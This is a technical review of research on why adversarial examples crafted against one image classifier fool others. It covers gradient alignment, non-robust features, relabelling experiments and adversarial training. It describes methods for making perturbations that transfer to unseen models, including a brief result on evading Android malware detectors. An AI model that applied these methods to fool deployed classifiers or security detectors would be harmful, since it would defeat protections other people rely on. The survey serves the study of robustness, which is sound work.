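The one-step version did less well, and the four source networks still classified up to 17% of photographs correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the combined gradient is almost orthogonal to each network's own. It need not be with only four networks, because the sum of four equally long, mutually orthogonal vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. If each of the four has a cosine of 0.02 with a fifth network's gradient, the sum has a cosine of about 0.04 with it, twice that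 of a single source. This advantage grows only with the square root of the number of sources, so the large gain in targeted transfer probably depends on what the many-step attack finds further from the photograph.

### How many directions harm a model

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many mutually orthogonal perturbations can fool a model at the same input. The more such perturbations each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

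Suppose that $k$ orthogonal directions each have a cosine of at least $a$ with the gradient, where $a>0$. The squared cosines between a vector and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so $ka^2\le1$, or $k\le1/a^2$. We can reach this limit by rotating the coordinates so that the gradient has $k$ equal positive entries and zeros elsewhere. Each of the first $k$ axes then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt k$ with the gradient, which is at least $a$ whenever $k\le1/a^2$. The largest possible number of directions is therefore $1/a^2$ rounded down, or the number of dimensions if that is smaller.

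To apply this, suppose that fooling the model means raising its loss by $\gamma$ with a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$. To first order, the perturbation must have a cosine of at least

$$a=\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}$$

with the gradient $g$. Tramèr and colleagues print this fraction upside down, and they also write that the number of directions grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows. The reverse is true, because the number is $(\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/\gamma)^2$. Since $\gamma/\lVert g\rVert$ is the distance to the boundary along the gradient, this is the square of the factor by which the attack overshoots. An attack three times as long as necessary has nine orthogonal directions available. If the ImageNet networks were linear, the overshoot of at least 15 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would give more than 200.

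Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations to MNIST digits using one network and tried them on another with a different number or arrangement of layers. The perturbations had an $L_2$ length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that fool the target | Random combinations that fool the source | Random combinations that fool the target |
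|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The first two columns of numbers are averages over the test images. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had fewer harmful directions than the fully connected networks and shared a much smaller proportion of them. A single step along the gradient transferred between convolutional networks 68% of the time, compared with 94% for the fully connected networks.

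Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance from digits to the decision boundary of a fully connected network, which averaged 1.64 in the adversarial direction. A perturbation of length 5 is about three times as long, so the lemma allows only about nine directions rather than 44. The source network in the 44-direction experiment was shallower, which may explain some of the difference. Averaging explains more of it. The number of directions depends on the inverse square of the distance, so a few digits very close to the boundary can greatly raise the average number of directions, and the most vulnerable digits had over 200.

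### The distance between two models' boundaries

The same researchers then directly compared the boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Starting from a test digit, they moved in a straight line and found where each of two models changed its answer. They did this towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test digit of another class, and towards a random image.

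For most pairs of models and all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit. With the logistic regression as the source, for example, its boundary was about 4 away from the digit in the direction of another digit, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The main exceptions came from attacks on the support vector machine. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because it uses a separate classifier for each digit, which changes how the direction of an attack is chosen.

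The average gap between the boundaries of two ordinary neural networks was 0.32 in the adversarial direction. A perturbation therefore needs an average length of about 1.96 to cross both boundaries, compared with 1.64 to cross the source network's. If the networks were linear and equally far from the digit, the ratio of these lengths would correspond to a cosine of 0.84. This estimate is rough, because the gap is an average of absolute differences and the target's boundary is sometimes the nearer one. It is still far above the cosine of about 0.02 for the networks of Liu and colleagues.

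The gap doubled to 0.63 when the target had gone through adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data. Crossing both boundaries then took a perturbation of about 2.27, still less than half the budget. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the adversarial training of the time mostly damaged the gradient an attacker would use and left the boundary roughly where it was. An attacker could avoid the damaged gradient by computing the perturbation on an ordinary network and then applying it to the target.

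### When the data make attacks transfer

Attacks can transfer because of a direction that can be computed from the data alone, without a model. Tramèr and colleagues consider two-class models of the form $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ is again the internal representation and $w$ the readout. They shift each input in the direction from its own class's average input to the other class's.

Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the classes' average representations, and let $\Delta$ be the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. If a perturbation could move the representations directly along $\delta_\phi$, shifting them by about $\lVert\delta_\phi\rVert$ would on average bring them to the boundary of an accurate model. But the perturbation acts on the input, so its effect on the representation may point partly elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues write that effect as $\alpha\,\delta_\phi+\beta\,\delta_\phi^\perp$,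 where $\delta_\phi^\perp$ is orthogonal to $\delta_\phi$ and equally long. They state that the perturbation fools the model on at least some inputs if $\Delta$ is much larger than the model's error rate and

$$\mathbb E(-y\alpha)\;\ge\;1+\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb E|\beta|,$$

where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The last term allows for the worst case, in which the sideways movement pushes the score back towards the correct class.

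The proof's value for that worst case is too low. If a unit vector has a cosine of $\Delta$ with one direction, its cosine with an orthogonal direction can be as high as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$, not $1-\Delta$. The numerator should therefore be $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$, which makes the condition stricter. This correction doesn't affect linear models, because their $\beta$ is zero.

The researchers tested the idea by training four kinds of model to tell 3s from 7s and adding a perturbation of length 4 to each test digit.

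| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | $\Delta$ | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

People could still read the shifted digits, though some showed faint traces of the other digit. For the quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, the correction raises the factor in front of $\mathbb E|\beta|$ from 0.96 to 1.69. Tramèr and colleagues infer from the printed condition that any accurate linear and quadratic models of this task must share adversarial examples. That inference needs checking against the stricter, corrected condition, but the measured accuracies do not depend on that condition.

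The same method worked on models that detect malware among Android apps from the Drebin dataset. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### An altered dataset where attacks do not transfer

Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing those examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by making a small change to the digits.

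They first trained a linear and a quadratic model on ordinary images of 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of one-step perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two models. They then allowed pixels to have negative values and changed two pixels in the centre of each image. These pixels had opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s, so their product always revealed the class.

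A linear model cannot use the product of these two pixels. If each pixel is positive equally often in both classes, no weight on it helps, so the model must still rely on the rest of the image. A quadratic model can give the product a large weight and classify every digit correctly from the two pixels.

After training on the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. An ordinary one-step attack fooled the linear model and had no effect on the quadratic one. Changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as flipping both signs, but that would leave the pixels' product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one. The linear model gives these pixels little or no weight, so flipping a sign there does not fool it. An attack has to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

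The attack fails to transfer because the two models' gradients are nearly orthogonal. If the quadratic model's score contains the term $c\,x_ix_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the central pixels, then its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $c\,x_j$. With a large enough $c$, nearly all of the gradient lies in these two pixels, where the linear model's gradient is close to zero. A long step does not help here. The case is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has the same property. But it does show that high accuracy and vulnerability are not enough for transfer, and that the models must also rely on some of the same patterns.

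### Gradient size, alignment and variability

On simpler tasks than ImageNet, the first-order formula predicts transfer well. Demontis and colleagues tested its two quantities, the size of the target's gradient and the cosine between the source and target gradients. They added a third, the variability of the source's loss, defined as the variance of the loss at a given attack point when the source model is retrained on different samples of the data. If the variance is high, the perturbation may exploit a feature of the loss that is specific to one sample of the data.

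Their main experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated everything ten times with different splits. For each kind of model they trained one version with weak regularisation and another with strong regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the model simple. The difference was largest for linear support vector machines:

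| Linear support vector machine | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors under a direct attack of length 1 | 96% | 19% |
| Cosine between source and target versions | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Average errors that its perturbations of length 2 cause on all the targets | 22% | 69% |

The weakly regularised model is easy to attack but a poor source of attacks on other models. Its weights depend heavily on the particular digits in its training sample, like those of the linear classifiers trained on few samples in the worked example. Strong regularisation removes much of this sampling noise, which makes the model harder to fool and its gradient more useful for attacking other models. At length 2, perturbations made on the strongly regularised model gave the weakly regularised model an error rate of 80%, compared with 27% for perturbations made on another weakly regularised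 model.

Across all pairs of models with gradients, the cosine had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations made on the source and on the target. This is expected, because for linear models the perturbation mostly follows the gradient. A better test is how well the cosine correlates with the ratio of errors caused by a transferred attack to errors caused by a direct attack. This correlation was 0.91 for perturbations of length 1. It was 0.69 in a second experiment on Android malware, where the attack could only add features to an app.

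Gradient size was useful for comparing vulnerability only between models of the same kind. For support vector machines with a curved boundary, Demontis and colleagues report an average gradient size of 0.16 with weak regularisation and 0.08 with strong, and a direct attack of length 1 caused more errors on the weakly regularised model. A logistic regression had the largest gradient but was not the most vulnerable model. Attacks transferred less well from source models whose loss was more variable.

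Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are an exception to this account. They have no gradient, but perturbations made using almost any other model caused errors on about half of the digits, even at length 1. In one tree, the answer depended on whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An $L_2$ attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold in each tree. The forests were much more robust in the malware experiment, where each attack changed only a few features.

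All the cosines in the digit experiment were between 0.12 and 0.88, compared with a typical value of 0.036 for random directions in 784 dimensions. The strong correlations therefore come from models whose gradients are clearly aligned, and they cannot show whether the cosine is equally informative between 0.01 and 0.04.

### Recent measurements

The gradients of two image networks may have a small cosine partly because each network's own gradient changes quickly as the image changes. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures this by averaging the cosine between a network's gradient at an image and its gradients at slightly altered copies of that image. The gradient's direction tends to shift under even tiny alterations in ordinary networks, but it stays much the same in networks trained to resist attacks.

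Suppose that 2% of the squared length of each network's gradient belongs to a stable part that both networks share, and the rest changes independently from point to point. The cosine between the two networks' gradients is then 0.02. If we averaged each network's gradient over 50 points, the changing part would largely cancel and the cosine would rise to about 0.5. An attack that moves far from the original input might depend more on such averages than on the gradient at the start, so alignment along its path could be much higher than the published cosines.

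*FlyHack* (2026) contains a more extreme case than that of Liu and colleagues. Its main subject is 50 models of the fly's visual system, wired according to a map of the fly's brain, but the researchers also trained convolutional networks of three sizes for comparison. Pairs of these networks that had the same size and differed only in their random seed had an average gradient cosine of −0.08. So, to first order, an attack on one should have slightly improved the other's performance, but half of the attacks transferred at a fixed budget. Among the fly models, the average cosine was 0.14 and the transfer rate was 61%.

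The evidence from the convolutional networks is thin. The 50% transfer rate represents 12 successes in 24 tests, which covered only three pairs, in both directions, under four conditions. Some of the individual cosines could also be positive, even though they average −0.08. When the researchers instead scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled its source, the order reversed, with 29% transferring between the convolutional networks and 15% between the fly models. They therefore treat these rates as descriptive only.

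The $1/\sqrt d$ baseline is especially unreliable for networks trained to resist attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that the gradients of such networks are close to zero for many pixels, which seem to have little effect on the networks' outputs. If two networks' gradients were zero for the same 90% of the values in a 32 by 32 colour image, the typical cosine between otherwise unrelated gradients would rise from 0.018 to 0.057.

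Comparing the networks' internal layers has not produced a better predictor of transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* scored pairs of networks by how similarly their layers respond to the same images. One score used only the layers that are easiest to compare. More similar networks tended to share more adversarial examples, but the relationship was weak for some network designs and attacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed on larger or more complex target networks.

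Longer steps do not always help either. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list perturbation size among the things that often increase transfer. But Gupta and colleagues, who made targeted attacks on ten small ResNets with different random seeds, found that allowing larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the source network without improving transfer. Liu and colleagues found the same with their targeted attacks. A long step can make many networks misclassify an image, but it does not make them all give the same wrong answer.

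## Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images

Tramèr and colleagues used altered digits to show that two accurate models can have different weaknesses if they rely on different patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that ordinary image classifiers rely on some of the same faint patterns. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so they learn to use anything in the photographs that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can replace them with those of another class. Separately trained models tend to learn the same patterns because the patterns come from the data, so a perturbation that replaces them should fool all the models.

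### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

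$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ well above zero but does not meet the second condition for any $\gamma\ge0$. It predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. If $f(x)=u\cdot x$, the worst perturbation of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ lowers $yf(x)$ by $\varepsilon\lVert u\rVert$, so the feature is non-robust once $\varepsilon\lVert u\rVert$ exceeds its usefulness.

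Ilyas and colleagues work out the case of two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best classifier is linear with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its sensitive direction depends only on the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each input has two independent coordinates:

| | Mean in the two classes | Standard deviation | Accuracy if used alone | Weight in the best classifier |
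|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | ±1 | 1 | 84% | 1 |
| Second coordinate | ±0.1 | 0.05 | 98% | 40 |

The best classifier that uses both coordinates is right 99% of the time. Shifting the second coordinate by 0.125 takes a typical point to the boundary, although the class means are 2 apart. Two classifiers trained on separate large samples will have nearly the same weights, so the same shift works against both. In the earlier worked example, the attack that transferred also removed the evidence of the true class. Here the first coordinate still contains that evidence, and someone who could see only that coordinate would notice no change.

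Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply in the online journal Distill, considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data. One could construct such a counterpart by adding to the robust feature a term that is zero on every natural image but changes steeply right beside it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes some features like this, such as a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. They rely on their main experiment to show that real classifiers use something more than this.

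### The relabelling experiment

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new class for each training photograph, perturbed the photograph so that the network would assign it to that class, and changed the label to match. The perturbations had an $L_2$ length of at most 0.5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), or about 2.3 steps per value on a 0 to 255 brightness scale if spread evenly. To a person, the altered photographs look mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

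They used two relabelling schemes, one that chose the new class at random and one that always took the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
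|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories are dogs.

Under the next-class scheme, no photograph of a dog in the training set had the label "dog". The new network could learn to recognise dogs only from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped it classify new photographs. The mixed features that the definition allows would not have helped either, because a perturbation would reverse only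 the useless part of such a feature, and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

The random scheme gives weaker evidence, even though its accuracies are higher. A small perturbation can also shift a robust feature towards the new class. When the labels are random, the feature is otherwise unrelated to the label, so a network can learn from this shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy under the random scheme to robust features.

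The next-class scheme avoids this problem because the robust features still point strongly to the original class. A network that relies on them will label every unaltered photograph as the next class. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test photographs and the next class for 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues then made the perturbations using an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. A network trained on those photographs gave the correct class for only 5.8% of test photographs and the next class for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned from features that people can see.

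Another commentator in Distill, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that it cannot have copied the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. It may have copied the features, but that is what they claim happens, and copied features would help only on new photographs that contained them.

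To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the next-class set and measured how often perturbations made on the original ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled photographs, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. The researchers suggest that non-robust features are also why several models share the harmful directions that Tramèr and colleagues found. But five designs and one source network are a small sample, and the comparison does not show how much of the transfer the features account for.

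### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't contain such features. He made targeted perturbations that fooled one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 while ten others still classified the images correctly. He limited the perturbations to 8 brightness steps in $L_\infty$ norm or a length of 2.5 in $L_2$ norm. He then tested them on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the next-class experiment with them.

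| | Ordinary attack, $L_\infty$ | Nakkiran's attack, $L_\infty$ | Ordinary attack, $L_2$ | Nakkiran's attack, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network gives the chosen class | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Newly trained network gives the chosen class | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the relabelled set: correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on the relabelled set: next class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

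The last two rows give results for unaltered test photographs. When trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned almost nothing except the images' visible content, which it associated with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran's ordinary targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred far more often than Liu and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet. The experiments were very different, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of 1,000 and all of Nakkiran's networks had the same design.

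An attack can succeed without transferring, as the two linear classifiers from the earlier worked example show. Their weights combine the shared signal $\mu$ with separate sampling noise. Averaging the weights of many other classifiers gives roughly $\mu$, and subtracting this average from the source's weights leaves the source's noise. With a signal of 3 and 341 samples, a typical point needs a step of 3.0 along the noise to cross the source's boundary, compared with 2.1 along the full weight vector. The step along the noise is nearly orthogonal to every other classifier's weights, so it barely changes their outputs. Nakkiran similarly describes a neural network's gradient as having a part that carries features of the target class and a random part, and ordinary attacks follow both.

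Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argues, have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9, where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

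Engstrom and colleagues respond that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They see Nakkiran's result as further evidence that useful features are linked to transfer, because his perturbations stopped transferring and also stopped being able to teach a new network. When they added his dataset to their comparison of the five designs, it fell on the same trend line. Both sides therefore agree that shared features can explain the attacks that transfer, but not every attack that succeeds on its source network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that succeed only on their source network "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

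It is less clear how strongly networks prefer non-robust features to visible ones. Engstrom and colleagues argue that networks do prefer non-robust features, because the network in their experiment gave the correct class more often than the next class (43.7% against 16.2%). When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an ordinary $L_\infty$ attack, the network gave the correct class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4%. He used a smaller network, larger perturbations and fewer attack steps, and any of these could have caused the difference.

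### The same mistake or a different one

If a perturbation works by adding features of a wrong class, other networks that use those features should predict that class too. In the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, this happened far more often than by chance. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues call it a "same mistake" when the target network predicts the same wrong class as the source, and a "different mistake" when it predicts another wrong class. Perturbations tended to cause the same mistake, and did so more often between networks where untargeted attacks transferred well. But different mistakes also occurred between very similar networks, whatever the size of the perturbation.

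With only ten classes, two networks will often agree by chance. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) therefore also reports results on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, where errors in random directions would agree about 1% of the time. Untargeted perturbations often caused both networks to make the same mistake. When targeted perturbations made on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the two networks gave the same wrong class 6.0% to 9.8% of the time, depending on the attack. When the networks made different mistakes after untargeted one-step attacks, the two wrong classes tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer. The networks may have responded slightly differently to the same added features, but aircraft from one manufacturer also look alike, so they may be easy to confuse for other reasons.

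Attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation hardly transferred. They failed even on a version of the source network saved after 80 of its 100 rounds of training.

Waseda and colleagues attribute different mistakes to networks using the same non-robust features in different ways. They illustrate this with two linear classifiers that use the same $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The first classifier weights the features $1,2,\dots,d$, and the second uses the same weights in reverse order. With 1,000 features and $\eta=0.11$, both are right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts the first 500 features by $2\eta$ towards the wrong class, the first classifier is still right more than 90% of the time, but the second is right less than 10% of the time.

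These two weight vectors are clearly related, with a cosine of about 0.5. But the perturbation has a cosine of about 0.92 with the second classifier's weights and 0.31 with the first's, so it lowers the second classifier's score three times as much. A perturbation need not point exactly along either model's gradient, so the alignment between two models does not determine how every perturbation transfers.

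The researchers then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs so that a ResNet-18 classified each as one chosen class and a VGG-16 as another, which succeeded for 95.4% of the photographs. They made two training sets from the same perturbed photographs, one labelled with the ResNet's predictions and the other with the VGG's, and trained new networks on each. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs.

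| Labels in the training set | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes given by the original ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Classes given by the original VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Three of the four networks did much better than the 10% expected by chance, so a single perturbation can contain useful features of two different classes. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the same experiment gave accuracies of 24% to 57%, also well above chance.

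The VGG design alone does not explain the 10.2%. When the researchers used two VGG-16s as the original networks, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with one network's answers and only 11.0% with the other's. The VGG network behind the 10.2% may have used patterns that a ResNet-18 cannot easily learn, or training may have gone wrong in both the 10.2% and 11.0% cases.

### Are the features useful for anything else?

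A pattern can predict labels without being part of what a picture shows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that nevertheless makes a classifier give a particular answer. They argue that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever its training objective, and tested this with three objectives that do not use labels:

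- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent altered copies of the same image in similar ways;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing parts of an image;
- diffusion, in which it removes noise.

For these tests, Li and colleagues used another kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues. Each image is made by altering a randomly chosen photograph until an ordinary classifier represents it internally like a second photograph. The image then gets the second photograph's label, though people still mostly see the first. Li and colleagues trained a network on these images with each objective, added a linear classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary photographs.

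On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images kept 65% of their normal accuracy. Networks trained by diffusion kept 14%, and those trained by contrastive learning kept 7%. When the images were made in the same way from an adversarially trained network, so that they contained mostly robust features, all three kinds of network kept between 78% and 88%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the worst of the four objectives kept 31% of their normal accuracy with the non-robust images and 79% with the robust images.

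Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. However, the low scores may show only that training without labels discards these features, even if they do predict the class. In the non-robust images, the label matches only a faint pattern, while everything visible comes from an unrelated photograph. Nothing in training without labels encourages a network to keep that pattern, and the linear classifier can use only what the network has kept. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also disputes that the features are meaningless, proposing that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

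Li and colleagues also question whether removing the non-robust features makes a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network trained in the ordinary way on the robust images was right 21.9% of the time under an $L_2$ attack of length 0.5, compared with 0% for one trained on the original photographs. Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks and obtained a similar figure, 18.9%. They report lower figures, such as 12.4%, for an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 brightness steps, but that test is harder because the budget allows an $L_2$ length of up to 0.87. The robust images seem to give some protection, though much less than adversarial training does.

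In their transfer experiment, attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that had all been trained with labels, despite their different designs. They transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s. Yet all four objectives produce representations that work well for classifying ordinary photographs. These results are consistent with an earlier remark by Engstrom and colleagues that a model will not necessarily learn every predictive pattern in its data. The patterns two networks share therefore depend on how they were trained as well as on the data. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) finds that, even among networks trained with labels, ordinary ones share fewer features with each other than with networks trained to resist very small perturbations.

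## Training that raises or lowers the similarity between models

If similar gradients cause attacks to transfer, then training that changes the similarity should also change how often attacks transfer. Retraining only the source does not change the length of the target's gradient. It can affect transfer only through the perturbation, because the first-order formula for the rise in the target's loss does not contain the length of the source's gradient. Retraining the target also changes the length of the target's gradient, and often its margin on each image.

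### Light adversarial training of the source

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* found that targeted attacks transfer better from source models adversarially trained to resist very small perturbations. *The Scissors Effect* ran a controlled test of the same idea with untargeted attacks, using six ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the other five were adversarially trained in the same way, with $L_\infty$ budgets from 0.5 to 8 brightness steps. The researchers used each network to perturb 500 photographs with a budget of 16 steps, then tested the results on two ordinary networks of different designs, Swin-B and ViT-B.

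| Source's training budget | Errors by Swin-B | Errors by ViT-B | Stable share of the source's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 86% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 62% | 79% | 98% |
| 8 | 44% | 63% | 28% |

The error rates include photographs that the target models misclassify even without an attack. The last column gives the estimated share of the gradient's squared length that stays the same when random noise changes each pixel value by up to one brightness step.

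Training against perturbations of half a brightness step more than doubled the errors on both targets, but it also made the source's gradient much more stable. If the target shares only the stable part, the cosine between the two gradients is proportional to the square root of the stable fraction. Raising that fraction from 50% to 99% therefore multiplies the cosine by about 1.4, which to first order has the same effect as making the attack step 1.4 times as long.

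Stability cannot explain the rest of the table. Between training budgets of 0.5 and 4, the stable share hardly changes, but Swin-B's errors fall from 88% to 62%. At a budget of 8, the gradient is less stable than the ordinary network's, yet the perturbations cause more errors, especially on ViT-B. *The Scissors Effect* cites an explanation by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who argue that adversarial training makes a source model smoother but, if too strong, also makes its gradients less similar to those of other models. The most strongly trained network was also less accurate, classifying 54.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

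A stable gradient can also produce a longer perturbation under the same $L_\infty$ budget. The attack moved each pixel value by 2 brightness steps per round for ten rounds, up to a limit of 16. A value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after eight rounds, whereas one that moves up or down at random typically ends about 6 steps from its starting point. The attack accumulated past gradients, which would have reduced this difference, but some of the improvement may still come from the perturbation's length rather than its direction.

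Adversarial training also reduces the fine detail in the gradient. By one measure, high spatial frequencies made up 55% of the gradient in the ordinary ResNet-50, but 31% and 35% in two adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training therefore changes several properties at once, any of which could help an attack transfer.

Targeted attacks improved too, though they still rarely worked. With randomly chosen target classes and a budget of 16, perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 caused Swin-B to predict the chosen class on 0.2% of photographs and Inception v3 on 0.6%. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 instead raised these rates to 2.7% and 5.2%.

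### When both models have had adversarial training

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares four designs of image classifier, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. To compare two networks, the researchers took each one's gradient at the same photograph and replaced every entry with 0 if its absolute value was at most 0.00001, and with its sign (+1 or −1) otherwise. They calculated the cosine between the two resulting lists and averaged it over 100 photographs.

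The average was close to zero for every pair that included an ordinary network and positive for every pair of adversarially trained ones. Ignoring the same pixels cannot by itself produce a positive average, because if the signs of the remaining entries were unrelated, matching and opposite signs would cancel over many photographs. The adversarially trained networks must therefore have gradients with the same sign at many of the pixels they are sensitive to. However, the score also depends on gradient size, because the fixed threshold sets more entries to zero for a network with a smaller gradient.

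The researchers then took 500 photographs that all the networks had classified correctly and applied untargeted, iterative perturbations of at most 4 brightness levels.

| Source | Target | Errors under a direct attack on the target | Errors under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 100% | 5.6% |
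| Adversarially trained network | Adversarially trained network of another design (average of 12 pairs) | 30.2% | 5.8% |

Perturbations made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks 1.4% to 3.6% of the time, so in absolute terms, attacks transferred only slightly better between adversarially trained networks. The difference is clearer relative to the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Between adversarially trained networks, transferred attacks succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct ones, depending on the pair. From the ordinary ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one, they succeeded about 1% as often, even though the two networks have the same design.

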